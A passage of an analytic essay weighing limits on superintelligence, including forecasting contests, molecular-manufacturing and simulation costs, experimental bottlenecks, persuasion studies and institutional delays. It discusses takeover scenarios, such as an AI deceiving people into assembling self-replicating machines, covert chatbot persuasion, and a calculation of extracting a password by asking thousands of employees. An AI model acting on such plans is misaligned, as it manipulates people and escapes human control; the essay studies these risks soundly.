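The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better in the individual ranking. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

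AI systems improved just as quickly in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In summer 2025 a bot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in spring 2026. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. No AI had won the Cup before September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

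The most careful form of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no bot team has clearly beaten the professional team. The Cup is evidence against a looser version, that AI would stay behind skilled individuals. But finishing first among hundreds of entrants also takes luck, and Metaculus asks about many things besides geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

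### A ceiling or a system still improving

If people and bots end up with the same score, the reason may be that neither can do better. A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, shows how this could happen. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the evidence available to everyone supports a probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

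p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. For an event that the evidence makes 70% likely, a perfect reasoner says 70% and expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Misjudging the probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the 0.21 that no reasoning can remove, so forecasters of quite different ability can get similar scores.

Nobody knows how much of the error in forecasting real events is irreducible. On ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in past contests) had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A forecaster who knew the future would score zero. The best score a perfect reasoner could get is somewhere between zero and 0.081, but we can't tell where from these scores alone.

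The best evidence that forecasting accuracy is near its limit comes from markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the questions for which ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a betting market. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than that price, and none beat it by more than luck would explain among so many entrants. A program that only copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top. Parity on these questions may show that the best people and the best AI systems both stay close to the market price, which already combines what many informed people think.

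That is a limit for forecasters who have the same public information as the market. It doesn't show that the market price is the best possible forecast, because a small advantage over the price would be hard to detect with so few questions.

The Metaculus results suggest that the bots haven't stopped improving. They closed almost all of the 20-point gap in about a year. The slowdown since spring is weak evidence that progress is stalling, because the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is within the range of chance, as a somewhat larger change would have been. Design also still makes a big difference, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten. If the four professionals who beat every bot did so by skill, even the best individual bot has room to improve.

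It would also be a coincidence if AI stopped improving at the level of the best human teams, unless those teams are near the limit of what can be predicted. One season of near-parity is consistent both with Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation and with AI going on to pull ahead. If bots stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while the models behind them get much better at other things, the explanation will look strong. A lead that grows from season to season would refute it.

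Either way, the ceiling on forecasting accuracy depends on the information available. A Tesla employee who has seen the delivery figures can forecast them better than a superforecaster who hasn't, without being more intelligent. Likewise, a government that has decided to call an election doesn't need to forecast whether there will be one.

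## Designing and building things in the physical world

Making something new, such as a better battery, takes more than good forecasts and sound theories. Somebody has to design it, build it and find out whether it works. In the best-known story about a superintelligence doing this, the system uses a computer to design molecule-sized machines that assemble themselves from simpler parts. It has no hands, so it gets people to make the first parts and combine them, without telling them what the parts are for. The first machines are crude, but they can build better ones, and before long the system can make things without human help.

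Yudkowsky ended *That Alien Message* with a plan of this kind. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he presented another version as a lower bound on what a real superintelligence would do. The AI needs very little power to start the plan, only an internet connection and some persuasion. But its designs have to be extraordinarily good, because parts that nobody has made before must work together after few or no trials.

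### What living cells prove

Living cells show that self-assembling molecular machines are possible. Inside a bacterium, machines called ribosomes link amino acids into chains, following instructions copied from the genes. Each chain folds into a protein with a definite shape, and some of these proteins become parts of new ribosomes. Atomically precise manufacturing means building structures in which every atom has a planned position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about a world in which AI does most research, takes the molecular machines in cells as proof that at least some kinds of this manufacturing can work.

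Defenders of the story also point to protein folding. A chain of amino acids could fold in far more ways than any computer could check, and Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could find the right fold without planet-sized computers. He has heard this less often since 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. DeepMind has since used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

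AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating its atoms, using patterns it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over about fifty years. A seemingly impossible calculation can therefore have a shortcut, but the shortcut may depend on decades of laboratory work. No comparable data exist for artificial molecular factories, because nobody has built such a factory.

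A protein designer has an easier task than someone who studies natural proteins. Natural proteins fold in complicated ways, but a designer can choose, from a huge number of possible chains, one whose folding is easy to predict. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular manufacturing, pointed this out in 1981. In 2003, long before AlphaFold, David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Still, a protein is only one part of a cell, which is a whole factory that evolution produced through billions of years of trial and error. The existence of cells shows that such factories are possible, but not that anyone could design one without trials.

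### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's own proposal went well beyond biology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, machines that would build almost any stable structure by moving reactive molecules into position. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold several atoms at once in a space about a nanometer across. Its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off where the assembler needed it.

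Drexler answered that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would press two molecules together in the right position and let them react, much as a ribosome does. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley granted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they do it in water. Chemistry in water can't produce steel or a silicon crystal, and Smalley asked what kind of chemistry the assemblers would use instead.

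Drexler seems to have been right about the fingers. That same year, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But this is far from running a factory, and nobody has built an assembler since. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. The disagreement matters less for the protein version of the story, because both men accepted that proteins can do this kind of work.

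### What it costs to simulate matter

For an AI system's designs to work at the first attempt, it has to predict how the parts will behave. The Schrödinger equation, known since 1926, is enough in principle, because it describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules. But every electron affects every other, so a program can't deal with them one at a time. If it allows ten possible values for an electron's position in each of three directions, one electron takes 10³ numbers to describe, and two take 10⁶, because each position of the first can occur with any position of the second. The 28 electrons in one unit of table salt take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

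Physicists therefore accept some error in exchange for speed. A popular shortcut works with the average density of the electrons, and its cost grows roughly as the cube of their number. Its simplest version often misjudges a material's band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have, by a factor of two or more. (The band gap determines the color of an LED, among other things.) A more accurate method has a cost that grows roughly as the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the first method takes a minute and the second takes 100 minutes:

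| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

In one comparison with measurements, even a very thorough version of the second method was off by 11% for zinc oxide and by 8% for diamond, which has an extremely simple structure.

Coupled cluster, the usual standard of accuracy for simulating molecules, takes computing time that grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. Doubling the size multiplies the time by 2⁷, or 128. If a molecule of 20 atoms takes an hour, one of 40 atoms takes more than five days, and one of 160 takes about 240 years. Many proteins have thousands of atoms. A computer a million times faster could handle a molecule only about seven times as big in the same time.

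Those computing requirements are for atoms that stand still. To follow their motion, a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second of a molecular machine's operation takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take about 32 years. Adding more processors would do little to shorten this time, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

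Better methods may exist. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, and chemists have used this to do coupled-cluster calculations on a protein of 644 atoms. Engineers also avoid most such calculations. To design a bridge, they use the measured strength of steel and allow a margin for error instead of solving the Schrödinger equation. Drexler planned to do the same with molecules, using stiff parts that would tolerate errors in the prediction. That seems sensible, but the margin has to be wide enough, and it's hard to know how wide that is for a part nobody has made.

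A simulation also needs accurate data about the particular thing being simulated. Someone who solved the equation exactly for pure silicon still couldn't give the exact band gap of a particular block, because the band gap depends on impurities that nobody has measured. The problem is much worse for living things, because nobody can work out which proteins a dog has from the laws of physics alone.

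One computational physicist examined the molecular-machine plan in five stages and guessed, with more than 99% confidence, that at least one would be impossible to compute in practice. That confidence looks too high for a guess about methods nobody has invented, especially after AlphaFold. But even if each stage had an independent 80% chance of working without experiments, all five would work only about a third of the time. The physicist accepts that an AI could choose a different plan or do the experiments, which would take longer and give people more chances to notice.

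Simulation is better at deciding what to test. A rough calculation might eliminate 90% of a thousand candidate materials, and a slower one might eliminate 90% of the rest, leaving ten to test in the laboratory. Such a prediction is still not a discovery. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, but materials scientists who analyzed them found "mostly junk", according to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*.

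### Amdahl's law

If a project needs experiments, they can become a serial bottleneck. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share p of the time goes to a part that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and building and testing take 40%, making thinking infinitely fast reduces the time it takes, p/s, to zero. The overall speedup, S, is then 1/0.4, or 2.5, so a project that used to take ten months still takes four.

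| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the first row, nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup, so a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish such a project only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster. The difference would be much larger in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking.

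Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) studies 207,000 research sessions and estimates how much AI could speed up science. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results for a scenario in which AI does everything except physical work. On the same budget, fields such as computing and mathematics would produce 15 to 16 times as much research. Biology, chemistry and materials science would produce only three to four times as much, because researchers in those fields spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

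Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 2.5 times for that share. The study's figure may be higher because the study holds the budget constant, which would presumably let a laboratory spend the savings on more technicians. The study's results come from a model that doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. Assuming wide adoption of late-2026 AI, the model gives an increase of about 1.4 times in chemistry and 2 times in statistics.

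### Kelly and Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the same objection without a formula. In a 2008 essay, he called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as aging "thinkism." Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, can discover how the body ages just by thinking about it. Somebody has to observe cells, animals and people, which takes as long as the processes themselves. He didn't think simulation would avoid the wait. A model runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and someone has to compare it with the real thing to check that the omission doesn't matter.

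Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar argument to skills. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps of doing it. Training on such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed argues that AI systems isolated in a data center could raise their test scores without getting better at the real work, and would have no way to detect this. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

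Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and makes an exception for programming, where the text is the product. For physical engineering, the argument is convincing as long as the system stays isolated. Once the system can direct a laboratory, it gets the missing feedback, but only as fast as the experiments finish. So Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but expects it to take longer and require a lot of contact with the world.

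Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic but accepts much of what Kelly says. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task benefits from a little more of it. Amodei lists five things that limit those returns:

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and so do many experiments on them.
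- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems, including chaotic ones, are very hard to predict even with excellent methods.
- Constraints from humans: clinical trials have legal requirements, and people may not want to change their habits.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, for example.

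Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a speedup of about ten times. He expects only a tenfold speedup even from millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, which shows how seriously he takes the limits. He also thinks the limits weaken over time, because an intelligent system can find new ways to experiment, such as learning from cells in a dish what researchers used to learn from live animals.

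In the project with 60% thinking, even instant thinking gives only a 2.5-fold speedup if the other 40%, the physical work, takes as long as before. For a tenfold speedup, better thinking would also have to make the physical work four times faster. Whether Amodei's estimate is realistic for such a project depends on whether AI could learn as much from experiments in a quarter of the time.

### Fewer experiments, and more at once

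Choosing better experiments can shorten the physical part. A team that tests 100 battery recipes one after another, with a week of charging and discharging for each, needs 100 weeks. A more intelligent team might see that 90 of the recipes can't work and test only the other ten, which would take ten weeks. It could also build all 100 batteries and test them in the same week.

The two methods can work together. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no experiments can pick out one theory from a thousand, and they don't always have to happen in order. For example, the theories could be numbered from 0 to 999 in ten-digit binary. If scientists can design a separate experiment to reveal each digit of the true theory's number, they can run all ten at once. In practice, they often can't design the next experiment before seeing the last result, so some of the work has to be done in sequence.

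*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and thinking is abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments and analyzing their results. AI could also reexamine old data, and people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories.

The paper concludes that AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It estimates that this would take about a thousand times as much research effort by the end of the decade, and raises the requirement to ten thousand times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It also predicts that AI will exceed even that by a wide margin. The tenfold allowance is the weak part of the argument, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, whereas in Amdahl's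 formula no amount can. How far thinking can replace experiments surely varies between fields. The paper also points out that overall progress could be very fast even if medicine made none, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. That may be right, but such progress would not achieve a specific medical goal, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

Some delays are very hard to remove. A trial with more patients may show sooner that a drug works, since a small benefit is easier to detect in a large group, but it won't reveal a side effect that takes five years to appear any sooner. Engineers can speed up a battery's aging by running it hot, but to interpret the results they need to know how heat changes the aging, which was learned from batteries that aged at normal speed.

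### Hypotheses waiting for a test

Survey data now offer some evidence on whether experiments hold scientists back when AI speeds up their thinking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

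Amdahl's law predicts this, but the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers were describing their own work, and Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. A longer backlog also isn't necessarily a bad sign. A laboratory that can test one idea a month will probably do better choosing from fifty ideas than from two, provided it can tell which are promising.

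Checking also takes time. Of those who save time with AI, 89% use more than a tenth of the saved time to check its output, and 46% use more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls this a "validation bottleneck". To check a prediction of what a new protein does, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics who use ChatGPT, and 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. However, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests. Liao and colleagues warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

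Robots can run the experiments quickly too, but software also has to identify correctly what they have made. In 2023 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, using recipes chosen by AI. Other chemists reexamined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misread its X-ray measurements.

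A more recent trial went better. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory in searching for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, an average of more than 6,000 per round, and cut the cost by 40%. Parallel testing can therefore be very effective when each test is small and quick. The rounds still had to happen one after another, and each took laboratory time, unlike the experiments in ARIA's simulated worlds.

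Many experiments can't be done on a plastic plate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. To get one, an AI system would need money and somebody willing to sell it the equipment.

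### How fast machines could multiply

Once a design works, producing it in quantity may be much faster than developing it. If machines can build more machines like themselves, their number grows exponentially, like the errors in a weather forecast, and a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if robots replaced human labor, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how quickly people build factories and robots today. Living things multiply faster, so it suggests that growth might eventually reach doubling times of days or weeks. The doubling time makes a huge difference:

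| Doubling time | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 40 years |
| 6 months | 10 years |
| 2 weeks | 9 months |
| 2 days | 40 days |
| 20 minutes (well-fed *E. coli* bacteria) | Less than 7 hours |

A factory's doubling time has to account for everything the factory depends on. Robots that can assemble copies of themselves in a month won't double every month if their chips come from a plant that takes three years to build. Their makers can use up existing stocks of chips and outbid other customers for a while, but after that the number of robots can't grow faster than the chip supply. In 2025, the paper compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". It expects early growth to be fairly gradual because people would have to build the first generations of robots.

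Energy and raw materials would allow a great deal of growth. People use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, and by the paper's estimate, solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much as we use now. But 100 times is less than seven doublings, so an industry that doubled every six months would reach that level in a little over three years. It would then have to slow down or find more energy elsewhere.

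The last row of the table shows why molecular machines are so prominent in stories about superintelligence. If a machine could copy itself as fast as a bacterium, almost all the time would go into making the first working one. Such growth soon stops, however. A single *E. coli* cell and its descendants would weigh as much as the Earth in less than two days if they kept doubling every 20 minutes, but in a flask they usually run out of food overnight.

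## Persuasion, institutions and other social limits

A company that wants to build a factory needs land, permits, suppliers and customers, however good its machines are. It depends on other people for all of these, and so would an AI system with the same goal. Critics of the claim that intelligence lets a system achieve its goals argue that people are hard to persuade and that institutions change slowly. Research from 2026 tested both arguments, with mixed results.

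### Where power comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on the distinction between intelligence and power. Human biology has barely changed since prehistoric times, so they attribute humanity's power to its knowledge and tools. By this measure, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, though their brains are no better.

On this view, an AI disaster would take two steps: AI systems would turn their growing abilities into power, and people would then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. Their argument doesn't require AI to stall, as they accept that its abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely.

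The history supports the distinction between intelligence and power, but it doesn't show that AI systems would stay weak. If knowledge and tools made people powerful, a system that can use those tools and invent new ones could become powerful in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will have AI too, so AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. Their argument holds as long as people can use AI systems that are about as capable and do what they are told.

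### Decades between invention and use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Electricity also took decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

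Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic developed a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could rely on doctors who had noticed the problem. A hospital with that experience will probably test the next program for longer, even if it is much better.

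In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They criticize both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Many critics only point out this delay, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps with more testing in computer simulations.

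It is sensible to ask how to remove the obstacles to useful AI, but removing them would make slow institutions a less dependable limit on what AI can do. It would increase the reach of AI systems in general, including any that people later regret trusting.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The economist Friedrich Hayek described another obstacle in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central planning of the economy. He wrote that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each have a little of this knowledge, it changes daily, and most of it never appears in statistics, so even a planner who reasoned perfectly would lack the data.

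Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit, so people use it without writing it down. A baker may know that the left oven runs hot and that the hospital always orders late before a holiday. An AI system would have to learn this at the bakery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need separate learning in each industry and sometimes in each organization. Privacy laws and business secrets also make it harder to combine what AI learns in different industries and organizations.

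However, AI systems increasingly work where this knowledge is. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. An assistant with access to such records could learn a lot about how a firm really works. People also tell chatbots about themselves. One research team invited people to try a new chatbot and asked those who already used AI to give it a summary of their preferences written by their usual assistant.

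This reply is strong for office work, weaker for work such as judging dough by touch, as a baker does, and weakest for facts that people have a reason to hide, such as the lowest price they would accept for their house. But Hayek's essay suggests that a system may not need to collect all this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. An AI system could respond to prices in the same way. Local knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to running a whole economy from one place, but a much smaller obstacle to making money in it.

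### Can AI out-persuade experts?

To get land or a permit, a system may have to change somebody's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

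The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. Some had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Further points for AI |
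|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could be due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

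Making the AI slower and briefer did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

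So it was possible to persuade better than the best human persuaders, but most of the advantage seems to come from supplying more material rather than better wording. That is quite different from stories in which a superintelligence knows exactly what to say to each listener. Studies disagree on how much such tailoring helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization made little difference.

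In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a clear effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part and were talking to strangers. A friend, or a doctor they trusted, might have been more persuasive than the debaters.

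### Eight weeks of hints

Few people outside an experiment argue with a chatbot about policy for 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which American voters used for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

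The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point with the campaign and by 21 points with the conversation. The 1-point change, on its own, could be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that many people never received the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people in the secret campaign hadn't come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never came across it. Among people who received at least one of the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hint took up 54 words, compared with 212 words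 in the open chat.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in lasting effects, because persuasion fades. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, but many of the hints were weeks old when they measured the effect of the secret campaign. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the campaign's effect was almost three times as large as in the whole group, though still far smaller than that of the open conversation. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest.

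People in the secret campaign rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have trouble persuading its users effectively without being noticed. However, the open chat changed participants' minds even though they thought it was trying to persuade them far more than the hints were. Noticing persuasion may lead people to stop using a chatbot, but it doesn't seem to protect them much if they keep using it.

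A determined company could do more to persuade people than this experiment did. The experiment used only a restrained instruction, and special training can make a model more persuasive. On the other hand, few people have firm views on basic income, so the researchers expect smaller effects on more familiar issues. Even a small effect can matter, though. If the 1-point effect were real and applied to a ballot with ten million voters, it would change about 100,000 votes.

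### Acting against one's own interest

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They thought people were already close to the limit, as with forecasting. Hackenburg and colleagues' results refute the broader claim that AI couldn't do much better than skilled persuaders at changing minds, but they don't refute the original prediction.

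People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a government policy, and very little by giving up part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Velez and colleagues measured only opinions. Neither team tried to get anyone to reveal a password, send their savings to a stranger, or break a safety rule at the risk of losing their job. The prediction also covers teams of people with simple automated tools, but Hackenburg's persuaders had to type every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text. Such a tool might have made a real difference, since the AI's advantage came largely from speed.

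The prediction is therefore still open, but the condition about self-interest may offer less protection than it seems. Victims of investment fraud believe the investment is good for them. A system that can change beliefs about as easily with false claims as with true ones could often get people to take harmful actions that they think are in their interest. We can't tell from either experiment how often this would work when thousands of dollars are at stake.

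### More code, few more releases

Software is a good test of the claim that institutions slow down results, because AI is very good at writing it and most of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code increased commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

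Far less of this reached users. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. For interactive tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review, and 20% more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They explain the gap by the work that people still do, such as reviewing and approving code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, each unit of one needs a fixed amount of the other, like left and right shoes, and at high values they are nearly interchangeable. In the standard formula, with both counting equally for the sake of illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

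output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's effort and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human term stays where it was. The result is much like Amdahl's law, but here the slow part is people's work instead of an experiment.

Chen and Stratton found a similar bottleneck inside firms. After a firm adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that part of the delay comes from the quality of the AI's code rather than from the institution. A more capable system that made fewer mistakes would need less review, which could remove that part of the delay. The rest depends on whether firms also let AI approve changes. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer thinks AI tools can clear up a slow step unless it is defined by technical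 or institutional knowledge, which is the problem Hayek described.

Flat app usage is harder to interpret. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a better app may replace a worse one, leaving total usage unchanged but users better off. Releases and downloads also measure success at only one kind of goal, getting other people to use something. A system that wrote software for its own use, to trade shares or search for security flaws, wouldn't need releases or downloads. The study shows that institutions greatly slow AI when its results have to pass through them, but some goals don't require that.

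### One willing person

The strongest reply to all these limits is that a system doesn't have to persuade everyone. Suppose that it wants a password from any employee of a large company, and that one person in a thousand would give it up. If it asks 5,000 people, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Average effects on opinion, like those in the persuasion experiments, are of little use for predicting the outcome in such a case, because success depends on the most willing person. But asking is also risky. If one in a hundred of 5,000 employees reports the request, the company will get about 50 reports. Some goals also require particular people. If two specific officers must both approve a payment, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is one in a million.

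Persuasion may not be necessary, because people willingly hand over access and authority when AI is useful. A firm gives an AI agent its email, its code and a budget because the agent saves money. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, several experts worry less about AI seizing control than about people who "happily hand over the keys" because it makes life easier. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which even Narayanan, a skeptic of superintelligence, foresees that chief executives could leave most or all of the big decisions in running a company to AI systems.

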